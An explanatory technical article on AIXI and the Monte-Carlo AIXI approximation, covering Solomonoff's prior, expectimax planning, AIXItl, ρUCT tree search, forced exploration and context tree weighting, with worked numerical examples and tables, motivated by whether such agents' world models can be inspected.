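# Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI and the inspectability of its world models

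## What is AIXI, and how does it choose an action?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction uses every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter explanations more weight. Sequential decision theory finds the best action for an agent that already knows the probability of each consequence. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the weighted average of explanations.

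AIXI is a standard for what an agent should do with unlimited computation, and no computer can run it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents a practical agent based on AIXI, which learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Both AIXI and the practical agent learn a world model from experience and choose their actions by planning with it, so someone who wants to know why such an agent acts as it does would want to read the model. Whether anyone can read it depends on what it consists of, so this section starts with the definition of AIXI.

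### Cycles, histories and environment models

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from a reward signal. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. For example, an agent learning chess might receive 1 at the end of a game it has won and 0 in every other cycle. The agent's only information about the environment is the history, which is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far.

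The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its horizon, the number of future cycles it considers when planning. A chess-playing agent with a horizon of one move considers only the reward for that move, which is nearly always 0, so it plays terribly. To play well, it needs a horizon much longer than a typical game.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the latest observation, or some compact "state", contains everything relevant to the future. AIXI instead treats the whole history as the state. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrated the intended scale with about 65,000 bits of action and percept per cycle, a life of some four billion cycles, and $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept in each cycle. Such an agent practically never meets the same situation twice, so it cannot rely on a table of past outcomes. It has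 to generalise, and its predictions depend on which regularities it expects to find.

An environment model, or world model, $\rho$ gives the probability $\rho(x_n \mid h a_n)$ of the next percept $x_n$ after history $h$ and action $a_n$. This probability can depend on the history in any way, but an action must not change the probability of earlier percepts. The true environment, $\mu$, has the same form, but the agent does not know $\mu$ and has only candidates for it.

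### A weighted average of models

Faced with a list of candidates, an agent could pick the one that fits best and trust it. AIXI follows Bayesian statistics and keeps them all. Each model $\rho$ starts with a prior weight $w_0^\rho$, a positive number that expresses how plausible the model is before any experience. The weights add up to 1, and the agent predicts with the mixture, the weighted average of all the models $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$ on the list:

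$$\xi(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid a_1 \ldots a_n) = \sum_i w_0^{\rho_i} \, \rho_i(x_1 \ldots x_n \mid a_1 \ldots a_n)$$

Here $a_1 \ldots a_n$ are the first $n$ actions and $x_1 \ldots x_n$ the first $n$ percepts. The agent learns only by adjusting the models' weights with Bayes' rule after every cycle. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the percept, and divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it. If a model gave the percept probability 0.8 and the mixture gave it 0.4, that model's weight doubles. If a model gave the percept probability 0, its weight becomes 0 and stays there.

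Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model. Any planning method that can use a single model can therefore use the mixture, so the agent's plans account for its uncertainty without a separate mechanism.

### Why short programs get more weight

Hutter took AIXI's list of environment models and their prior weights from Solomonoff. Both definitions use a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and a universal one, $U$, can run any program, including programs that imitate other Turing machines. AIXI's list includes every environment model that a program on $U$ can compute.

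The weights depend on program length. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ produce it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a line of code prints it. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, because nothing much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The number depends on the choice of $U$, but only up to a constant. To move a program from one universal machine to another, it is enough to put an interpreter of fixed length in front of it.

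Solomonoff's prior turns length into probability. Feed $U$ with the results of fair coin flips in place of a program. A particular program $q$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the prior for a string $x$ is the total probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q) = x*} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The star means "followed by anything", and the sum leaves out programs that merely add unread bits to a shorter one. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution. The shortest program for $x$ alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$, so strings with a short description get a high prior. Hutter often traces the construction to two old maxims. The prior keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the evidence, as Epicurus advised, and gives simpler ones more weight, following Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

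### The equation, from the inside out

An environment differs from a string in that it takes the agent's actions as input. Once the prior allows for that, the whole agent fits into one line, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likes to present it. Let $t$ be the current cycle, $m$ the horizon, and $n = t + m - 1$ the last cycle that the agent considers. AIXI then performs the action

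$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{o_n r_n} \big[ r_t + \cdots + r_n \big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_n) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_n r_n} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

with $o$ for observations and $r$ for rewards. The line is easiest to follow from right to left.

The last sum runs over the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_n$ as input, output exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_n r_n$. The first $t-1$ of these percepts have already happened, so a program that gets even one of them wrong contributes nothing anywhere in the formula. The remaining percepts describe one possible future. Each program in the sum adds its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the result is the total weight of all programs that reproduce the past and predict this particular future given these actions.

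These programs are deterministic, but a mixture of them can behave just like a random process, so the equation also covers worlds with dice and noisy sensors. Veness and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the equation in which the last sum runs over probabilistic models $\rho$, each with weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$. This is the mixture from above with Solomonoff's weights.

The square bracket contains the total reward for one possible future. To its left, sums and maxima alternate, with one pair for each cycle of the horizon. A sum over percepts averages over what the environment might do, and a maximum over actions selects the best action available at that point. The order has to be chronological because the agent can react to the percept of cycle $t$ when it picks its action in cycle $t+1$, but it has not yet seen the percept of cycle $t+1$. Chess programs alternate maxima and minima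 for the same reason. An environment need not be an opponent, so AIXI uses an average instead of a minimum. This exact form of planning is called expectimax.

The outermost operation, arg max, returns the best first action instead of its value. The agent performs that action and receives a real percept. It then discards the programs that predicted something else and starts the calculation again.

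Hutter leaves out one step of Bayes' rule because it would not change which action the agent chooses. The weights of the surviving programs do not add up to 1, so a proper average would divide by their total, but that total is the same for every action the agent is considering.

### Three programs and two actions

Suppose, for example, that only three programs are consistent with the agent's history, with lengths of 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 when divided by their sum of 7/16. The agent can choose between two actions, L and R. Action L gives a reward of 1 under all three programs. Action R gives a reward of 2 under the 3-bit program and 0 under the other two. The agent observes only the reward.

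With a horizon of one cycle, L is worth 1 and R is worth 2/7 × 2 = 4/7, so the agent takes L.

Now let the horizon be 2. If the agent begins with L, it earns 1 and learns nothing, because all three programs predicted that payment. It then takes L again, for a total of 2. If it begins with R, the payment is 2 with probability 2/7. Only the 3-bit program predicted that payment, so the agent repeats R, for a total of 4. With probability 5/7 the payment is 0, which rules out the 3-bit program, and the agent switches to L, for a total of 1. The average total from beginning with R is 2/7 × 4 + 5/7 × 1 = 13/7, or about 1.86, so L is still the better first action.

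At horizon 3, R becomes the better first action. Starting with L yields 1 plus the best two-cycle value of 2, for a total of 3. Starting with R yields 6 with probability 2/7 and 2 with probability 5/7, an average of 22/7, or about 3.14.

| Horizon | Value of starting with L | Value of starting with R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/7 | L |
| 2 | 2 | 13/7 | L |
| 3 | 3 | 22/7 | R |

So the agent tries R, although R is probably the worse action. The first reward from R shows whether the 3-bit program is correct, and with two more cycles to come, the chance of higher rewards outweighs the likely loss. The formula has no term that rewards curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes this as AIXI's implicit solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The agent gathers information only when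 it expects the information to raise its reward.

More generally, if the 3-bit program has weight $p$, starting with R is worth $2mp + (m-1)(1-p)$ and staying with L is worth $m$. R is worth more when the horizon $m$ is greater than $1/p - 1$. For $p = 2/7$, the threshold is 2.5 cycles.

The 2-bit and 4-bit programs in the example make identical predictions for both actions, so no experience can distinguish them. After a payment of 0 from R, their weights are 4/5 and 1/5, and these never change. This matters for reading AIXI's world model, which is a collection of such programs, many of which may differ only in how they are written. Hutter located the agent's knowledge in the short programs and noted that any ontology, any division of the world into kinds of things, is only implicit in them. In the 2003 article, he had speculated that a person who analysed such programs for realistic environments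 might find familiar AI techniques in them. He called this pure speculation, and nobody has been able to check it because AIXI cannot be run.

### How quickly the mixture learns to predict

The case for the mixture rests on a theorem. Add up, over all cycles, the expected squared difference between the probabilities that the mixture gives to the next percept and the true ones. For the mixture over all programs, the total never exceeds the Kolmogorov complexity of the true environment times ln 2:

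$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu \Big[ \sum_{x_k} \big( \mu(x_k \mid h_k) - \xi(x_k \mid h_k) \big)^2 \Big] \le K(\mu) \ln 2$$

Here $h_k$ is the history before percept $k$, including the action just taken, and the expectation runs over the histories that $\mu$ can produce. The right-hand side does not grow with $n$. If the shortest program for the environment has 1,000 bits, the total error over unlimited cycles is at most 693, so the expected squared error can reach 0.01 in at most about 69,000 cycles. It is below 0.01 in all the others, but nobody can tell in advance which cycles will have the larger errors.

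The proof relies on the weight $w$ that the mixture gives $\mu$. Because of this weight, the mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least $w$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of $\mu$'s probability to the mixture's is therefore at most $-\ln w$, however long the sequence is. This logarithm is a sum of one term per cycle, and the expected value of each term is at least the expected squared error in that cycle. The total expected squared error is therefore at most $-\ln w$, which equals $K(\mu) \ln 2$ when $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$.

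Veness and colleagues prove a more general version that holds for any list of models, even one that doesn't include $\mu$. The total error is at most $-\ln w_0^\rho$ plus a measure of how far $\rho$ diverges from $\mu$, where $\rho$ is the model on the list that minimizes this sum. A mixture therefore keeps predicting badly only if its list contains no good model.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is computable, since otherwise $K(\mu)$ is not finite, and that the agent has the exact mixture, which requires unlimited computing power. It also covers only prediction errors for the actions that the agent actually takes, so accurate prediction along that path does not guarantee good action. Suppose that the agent with horizon 2 from the example looks two cycles ahead in every cycle, and that the 3-bit program is the truth. The agent picks L forever. It predicts every payment correctly,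 so its total error is zero, but it earns half of what it could. Hutter showed that a passive forecaster's average loss approaches that of someone who knows $\mu$, but he pointed out that no comparable bound can hold for an agent whose actions change what it sees.

### What kind of optimum this is

Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. Another agent may do better in any single environment.

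In 2003 Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be universally optimal, in the sense that no program could learn to solve problems in significantly fewer cycles. But *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), a survey with experiments, reports that AIXI in general explores too little to be asymptotically optimal, which would mean eventually acting as well as an agent that knows $\mu$, and that a bad prior can make it perform poorly forever. One remedy is to force some exploration. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent draws one model at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists this among the ways to alleviate the problem.

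The three programs show that the agent's choice can depend heavily on the prior. If the universal machine is one on which the program that favours R has 2 bits and its 2-bit rival has 3, R is worth 8/7 in a single cycle and the agent tries it immediately. If the program that favours R instead takes 23 bits while the other two keep their lengths, the agent stays with L unless its horizon exceeds 2.6 million cycles. In theory, changing the machine shifts complexities by no more than a constant. But 20 extra bits reduce a program's weight by a factor of about a million, which an agent with a finite lifetime may never overcome.

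Hutter also models AIXI and its environment as separate machines that exchange symbols but cannot access each other's working memory. AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so it cannot consider the possibility that the environment contains its own workings or another AIXI.

A universal agent does not need a world model. The established universal agents, including AIXI, are all model-based, but Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved an optimality result for an agent that has no environment model. It predicts its own future reward from the history and the action, without simulating the environment. Such an agent would have no world model to inspect, unlike AIXI and its descendants.

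### Why no computer can run it

The last sum in the equation has infinitely many terms, but long programs contribute very little to it. The main obstacle to computing the sum is that some programs run forever without producing their next percept. A program that has run for a billion steps without producing one might do so on the next step or might loop forever, and no general procedure can determine which. If the program is short, the difference can change the sum substantially. A computer can raise a lower bound on the sum by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close the bound is to the true value.

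Hutter concluded that AIXI is computable only in the limit, meaning that some procedure would output a series of actions and eventually settle on the right one, although an observer could never be sure that it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI in its standard form, with an infinite horizon, is not computable even in the limit. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would be a correct choice, but a procedure that works with ever better approximations can never establish that the values are equal, so it may switch between the actions forever. The other obstacle is that the original definition of value for infinite horizons counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, which no finite computation can confirm.

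Leike and Hutter thought this mattered, even though nobody could run AIXI anyway, because an ideal that no ordinary computation can approach would be useless as a guide to building anything. Their modest repair is to let the agent take any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, so that ties stop mattering. With this change and a reworked definition of value, there is an anytime algorithm, which a person can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer and which gets arbitrarily close to the right answer if it runs long enough. Approximating AIXI is therefore a coherent aim, though the result doesn't establish how long the algorithm must run.

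The computation could take a very long time, because the definition of AIXI does not penalize computation. Hutter illustrates this with an RSA-encrypted message that AIXI receives along with the public key. The rule for recovering the message is short: find the prime factors of the key, then decrypt. Carrying it out is extremely slow, but the task is easy for AIXI by the only measure that the definition uses, which is the number of interaction cycles needed.

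### AIXItl, and the two parts to replace

Hutter's own attempt at a computable version is AIXI*tl*, which limits programs to a length of $l$ bits and a running time of $t$ steps per cycle. He first considered imposing the limits on the environment models and leaving the planning as it was. The resulting agent would match any brute-force planner within the same limits, up to a factor of $2^l$ in computing time. Hutter dismissed this as uninteresting in practice, since a chess program that searches by brute force in reasonable time is a very poor player. He therefore applied the limits to candidate agents, programs that propose an action and attach an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXI*tl* works like this:

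1. It goes through all possible proofs up to a set length $l_P$ and keeps every program for which one of them proves that the program never overestimates its own expected reward.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps. If a program has not finished by then, its estimate counts as 0.
4. It performs the action that comes with the highest estimate.

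The proofs prevent a program from winning with an inflated estimate. AIXI*tl* does at least as well, by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. A program that acts well is still excluded if it has no short enough proof of its estimates.

AIXI*tl* needs too much computation to be practical. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. If programs can be up to $l = 100$ bits long, about a dozen characters of text, there are up to $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ of them. At a nanosecond for each, one cycle would last about 40 trillion years. The search for proofs of length up to $l_P$ before the first cycle takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, which is far more, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. By 2012 Hutter had described AIXI*tl* as computationally intractable.

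Veness and colleagues divided the AIXI equation into two parts and looked for a way to approximate each with less computation. The first part is planning, the alternation of maxima and sums. Computing it exactly takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and four possible percepts, there are 8 combinations per cycle, which makes about a billion futures at horizon 10 and about $10^{18}$ at horizon 20. They replaced this exact computation with a tree search that samples futures at random.

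The second part is learning, the sum over all programs. "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces this sum with a mixture over a much smaller class of models, context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A computer can update this mixture quickly, and it keeps the preference for simplicity and some of the generality. The general form of the prediction bound still applies, but the guarantee is only as good as the best model in the smaller class.

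## How can random sampling replace AIXI's exhaustive look-ahead?

Exact expectimax has to examine many futures even in a tiny problem such as the 1d-maze, one of the tests that Veness and colleagues gave their agent. The maze is a row of four cells in which the agent can move left or right. Every observation is the same, and the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the third cell and 0 otherwise. Two actions and two possible percepts make four combinations per cycle, so a horizon of 10 cycles contains $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 futures. The agent planned 10 cycles ahead in this maze but sampled only 500 futures before each action.

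Expectimax averages over percepts and maximizes over actions. Sampling handles the averages easily, because a random sample gives a fair estimate of an average however many outcomes are possible. The maxima are harder to estimate, because if the sampled actions were also random, the samples would show how much reward an agent collects by acting randomly, whereas planning requires an estimate of how much it would collect by acting well. The search therefore has to identify good actions as it samples and sample those more often.

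The agent does this with ρUCT, which extends UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT in 2006, and it soon worked well in programs that play the board game Go. The ρ stands for the environment model, possibly a mixture, that supplies the imagined percepts.

### One simulation, step by step

ρUCT builds a tree in memory, and each node of the tree represents a history. If the history ends with a percept, it is the agent's turn to act, and the node is a decision node. If the history ends with an action, the environment moves next, and the node is a chance node. The two kinds alternate, just as maxima and sums alternate in expectimax. Every node stores a visit count and an average return, where the return is the total reward from that node to the horizon.

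The search starts at the root, which represents the agent's real history, and repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** The search moves down the tree. At a decision node it picks an action with the formula below. At a chance node it draws one percept at random, using the probabilities that the environment model gives.
2. **Expansion.** When it draws a percept that has not come up at that chance node before, it adds a new decision node for it.
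3. **Simulation.** From the new node it continues to the horizon without storing anything. A simple rule, the rollout policy, picks the actions, and the environment model again supplies the percepts.
4. **Backpropagation.** The search goes back up the path. At each node it adds 1 to the visit count and works the new return into the average.

For example, if a node has 5 visits and an average of 2.4, and the next simulation returns 3, the new average is (5 × 2.4 + 3)/6 = 2.5.

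When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It can stop the search at any moment and still have an answer, which tends to improve with more simulations. After the real percept arrives, the agent can keep the part of the tree that starts from what actually happened and delete the rest.

The ρUCT tree contains only percepts that the search has sampled at least once. This matters most when there are many possible observations. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold either player's mark, which makes $3^9$ = 19,683 possible observations. A full expectimax tree has a branch for each one after every move, including boards that cannot follow from the current one. In ρUCT, a board rarely gets a branch if the model assigns it a very low probability.

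### Which action to sample next

Each decision node poses a problem that statisticians know as the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Always playing the machine with the best record so far risks missing a better one that started badly, while trying all of them equally wastes money on the poor ones. The standard answer, the upper confidence bound or UCB rule, adds a bonus to each machine's average. The bonus is large for machines with few plays. ρUCT applies the rule at every decision node and selects the action

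$$a_{\text{UCB}}(h) = \arg\max_{a} \left[ \frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}} \right]$$

Here $h$ is the history at the node, and $ha$ is that history followed by action $a$. $\hat{V}(ha)$ is the average return of the simulations that took $a$ at this node. $T(h)$ is the node's visit count, and $T(ha)$ is the number of those visits that took $a$. $m$ is the remaining horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards in one cycle. Dividing by $m(\beta - \alpha)$ scales the returns to an interval of length 1, as the UCB rule requires. The designer chooses the positive constant $C$. The search tries every action at a node once before it repeats any.

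Suppose 3 cycles remain and rewards range from 0 to 2, so $m(\beta - \alpha) = 6$. The node has 20 visits. Action L has 15 of them, with an average return of 3.0, and action R has 5, with an average return of 2.4. Dividing by 6 puts these averages on the common scale, at 0.5 for L and 0.4 for R. The square-root term is $\sqrt{\ln 20 / 15}$ = 0.447 for L and $\sqrt{\ln 20 / 5}$ = 0.774 for R.

| $C$ | Score of L | Score of R | Selected |
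|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.447 = 0.947 | 0.4 + 0.774 = 1.174 | R |
| 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.045 = 0.545 | 0.4 + 0.077 = 0.477 | L |

The search chooses R next if $C$ is above about 0.31, and L if it is below. If the averages stayed the same, a search with $C = 1$ would visit R six more times before returning to L. With $C = 0.1$, it would not try R again until the node had about 490 visits, nearly all of the 500 simulations allowed.

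So $C$ determines the shape of the tree. A low value produces a deep, narrow tree, because the search keeps following the actions that look best. A high value spreads the visits and produces a short, bushy tree. A narrow search can reach further ahead, but it may neglect a good action whose first few samples were unlucky. Aslanides and colleagues give $\sqrt{2}$ as the usual setting.

### Rollout policies

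In most of their experiments, Veness and colleagues used the simplest rollout policy, which picks every action uniformly at random. A new node's first estimate is therefore the return from acting randomly from that point on. This estimate is crude, but it takes little computation and often distinguishes a promising position from a hopeless one. As the number of simulations grows, the tree extends further towards the horizon and the rollouts get shorter. In the limit, the tree becomes the full expectimax tree and the rollout policy no longer affects the result.

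With 500 simulations the search is far from that limit, so a better rollout policy can help a great deal. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a predictor on the actions ρUCT had chosen and used its predictions as the rollout policy. This clearly improved the agent's performance in a small maze, and the other problems they tried showed a similar effect. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), Guez, Silver and Dayan instead used a planner that learned from real experience which actions had worked well in which states. Its rollouts followed those estimates about half the time and were random otherwise, because always following them would keep the rollouts too close to what the agent already knows.

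### Beliefs that change inside the search

Ordinary UCT plans with a simulator whose rules stay fixed, and its nodes are states, such as positions on a Go board. ρUCT has no states to work with, so its nodes are whole histories. It can therefore use any environment model, but it wastes effort. If an agent in a corridor steps left and then right, it is back where it started, yet ρUCT treats this as a new situation with its own branch. Aslanides and colleagues ran ρUCT in small grid mazes and found that it considers many such circular plans and can be very inefficient even there.

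Histories also allow the agent to learn within an imagined future. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter account of the same agent, describe this as the main subtlety of the extension. When the search draws a percept, it adds the percept to the imagined history, and the model makes its next prediction as if the percept had happened. With a mixture, the weights of the models therefore change along each branch. An action that would reveal which model is right leads to branches in which the agent knows more and can choose better, and the higher returns from those branches raise that action's average return. The plan thus takes into account the value of information, which made AIXI try the worse-looking action in the three-program example.

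After every simulation, the agent must restore its model to the state it was in before the imagined updates. Veness and colleagues do this by going through the imagined percepts in reverse and undoing each update, so the amount of work depends on the length of the horizon and not on how long the agent has been running.

For many other kinds of model, applying Bayes' rule at every simulated step takes too much computation. The planner of Guez and colleagues avoids this by drawing a single model at random, according to the current weights, at the start of each simulation and using it all the way to the horizon. No update is necessary because a simulation reaches only the nodes that its model can produce. For example, if a reward is possible under only one model, only simulations that drew this model reach the node behind that reward, so everything below the node comes from that model. Sampling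 once per simulation gives the same probabilities at every node as updating at every step. ρUCT can update at every step because the agent's mixture of context trees needs unusually little computation to update.

### What the search guarantees

Veness and colleagues state that ρUCT is consistent. For any margin $\epsilon > 0$ and any history $h$,

$$\lim_{T(h) \to \infty} \Pr\left( \left| V^m(h) - \hat{V}^m(h) \right| \le \epsilon \right) = 1$$

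where $V^m(h)$ is the exact expectimax value with horizon $m$ and $\hat{V}^m(h)$ is the estimate from the search. The probability of choosing an inferior action also goes to zero. Their argument treats each history as a state, which turns the problem into one that the UCT theorem of 2006 already covers.

The guarantee applies to the model that supplies the samples. Veness and colleagues state it for the true environment, but the agent searches with a learned model. If that model is wrong, more simulations bring the plan closer to the best plan under the model, which may not be the best plan in the true environment.

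The proof of the UCT theorem also has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that it relies on a lemma whose conditions do not hold inside a tree. The logarithm in the selection formula suits slot machines, where each payout is independent of the others. But the returns at a node high in a tree depend on which actions the search picks further down, and those depend on earlier returns. The original proof also needs the chance of a large error to shrink exponentially, which is unlikely to hold in general even for ordinary slot machines. Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the bonus. For an action with $s$ of a node's $t$ visits, their bonus grows as $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln t / s}$, so the search returns to neglected actions more often.

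*Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repaired proof covers only environments where each action has only one possible outcome, and extends it to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. ρUCT meets that condition because the model's prediction after a given history doesn't change during a search. But the agent that Veness and colleagues built uses the logarithmic bonus, which neither proof covers. The agent's convergence is plausible, and nobody has refuted it, but the argument Veness and colleagues cite for it is incomplete.

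None of this indicates how many simulations are enough, and in the worst case the number is enormous. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of choices in which the agent can stop and collect a reward or go on. With 25 steps, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.96, and the reward falls by 0.04 with each step until the last exit gives nothing. Only an agent that takes all 25 steps receives 1. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, the rewards it samples favour stopping early. With a bonus that grows as $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, the same rate as in the repaired proof, the search needs more than $10^{100}$ simulations to find the best path even once, whereas enumerating all paths takes $2^{25}$ steps, or about 34 million. With the logarithmic bonus, the number of simulations needed for a chain of only 16 steps has about 31 billion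 digits.

These chains are built to mislead the search. The selection formula of the Go program AlphaGo has the same weakness if its neural network favours neither action, but AlphaGo still beat one of the world's best players. About 1,000 simulations per action were enough for the MC-AIXI agent to perform well on most of the test problems. The worst case shows that the guarantee is no reason to trust a particular plan. Whether a plan can be trusted depends on whether good actions start to look good early in the search.

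### Why the agent still needs random actions

The MC-AIXI agent cannot simply follow ρUCT's recommendations, even though ρUCT takes the value of information into account. The agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the problem, because a longer search would have taken too much time. ρUCT therefore favors an exploratory action only if the benefit arrives within those few cycles, however long the agent still has to live. AIXI does not have this limitation because its horizon can cover its whole remaining life.

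Veness and colleagues therefore force the agent to explore. In cycle $t$ of the learning phase, it picks a random action instead of using the search with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$. In the 1d-maze, with $\epsilon = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this probability falls to about 0.33 after 100 cycles. In Pac-Man, with $\epsilon = 0.9999$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$, it takes about 100,000 cycles to fall to 0.37. They turned the random actions off when they later measured how well the agent played.

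AIXI's own exploration is selective and, as Genewein and colleagues note, stops once the agent is certain enough about its environment. A random action is as likely to repeat a known mistake as to test something the agent is unsure about. With forced exploration, much of the experience used to build the agent's world model, and nearly all of the early experience, comes from such random actions.

Experiments by Aslanides and colleagues show that a short horizon can hinder agents that rely on planning. Their agents searched for a source of reward in a 10-by-10 grid maze, with a horizon of 6 and 600 simulations per action. The Bayesian agents effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In a larger maze, one of them settled at a poor source although there was a better one elsewhere. Thompson sampling, which should explore enough in theory, did even worse. When the agent drew a model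 that placed the source more than six steps away, no plan within its horizon reached the reward, so it had no reason to prefer any direction.

### How much the tree contributes

One-step rollout planning is a simpler method that doesn't build a search tree. It tries each possible first action many times, continues every simulation at random, and takes the action with the highest average return. It does not converge to the expectimax value, because the actions after the first are random rather than the best available. Veness and colleagues substituted it for ρUCT, kept the learned model, the horizon, the random rollouts and the number of simulations the same, and compared the average reward per cycle.

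| Problem | ρUCT | One-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1d-maze | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |

ρUCT was never worse, but only Extended Tiger shows a large difference. In this game, one of two doors hides a pot of gold worth 30 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening costs 1 and reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy, but it works only while the agent is sitting, and the agent must stand up before it can open a door. After two reports that agree, the agent can be 97% sure where the gold is, and opening that door is worth about 26 on average. The one-step planner cannot see this when it considers standing up. Its imagined continuation opens either door with equal probability,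 which costs 35 on average, so standing up looks like a mistake. Its score of −0.97 is close to the −1 per cycle of an agent that listens forever. In the ordinary Tiger game the agent doesn't have to stand up first. Opening the door is itself the first action, so the one-step planner evaluates it correctly and does almost as well as ρUCT.

Veness and colleagues expect the tree to help most where a few percepts are much more likely than the rest, because the search can then plan deeply along the likely branches. In very noisy environments, they expect it to do about as well as simple rollouts. They think the differences on the other problems were small because they chose modest tests, where planning several steps ahead matters less than learning an accurate model.

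## How can context trees replace the mixture over all programs?

The MC-AIXI agent replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, simple models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. There are too many trees to evaluate one by one, but context tree weighting (CTW) computes their exact mixture with a short calculation for each bit. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presented CTW as a data compression method, in which better predictions produce shorter files. Veness and colleagues adapted it for an agent, and a textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still teaches CTW with Monte Carlo tree search as a way to approximate AIXI.

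### Trees that look back a variable distance

One way to predict the next bit in a history of bits is to keep a separate probability for every combination of the last few bits, but the number of combinations doubles with each bit of memory. It grows even faster with larger alphabets. *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (Kontoyiannis, 2023) gives the example of a sequence drawn from a four-letter alphabet, where each letter depends on the previous five. Describing it takes more than 3,000 numbers, and most data sets are too small to estimate them all well.

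A prediction suffix tree saves numbers by looking back further in some cases than in others. Here is an example with three leaves, which Willems and colleagues use:

| End of the history | Leaf | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| …1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| …10 | 01 | 0.3 |
| …00 | 00 | 0.5 |

To make a prediction, the algorithm starts at the root of the tree and follows the branch for the last bit. If that bit is 1, the branch ends in a leaf, and earlier bits make no difference. If it is 0, the algorithm follows a second branch for the bit before it. A leaf's name lists the bits on its path, most recent first, so leaf 01 covers histories that end in 10. The history 1110 leads to this leaf, which gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

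The probability of a longer string is the product of the predictions for its bits. If the history ends in 010, the tree gives the continuation 0110100 a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.0060.

### Estimating the probability at a leaf

The agent doesn't know the probabilities at the leaves and has to estimate them from what it has seen. It uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

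$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

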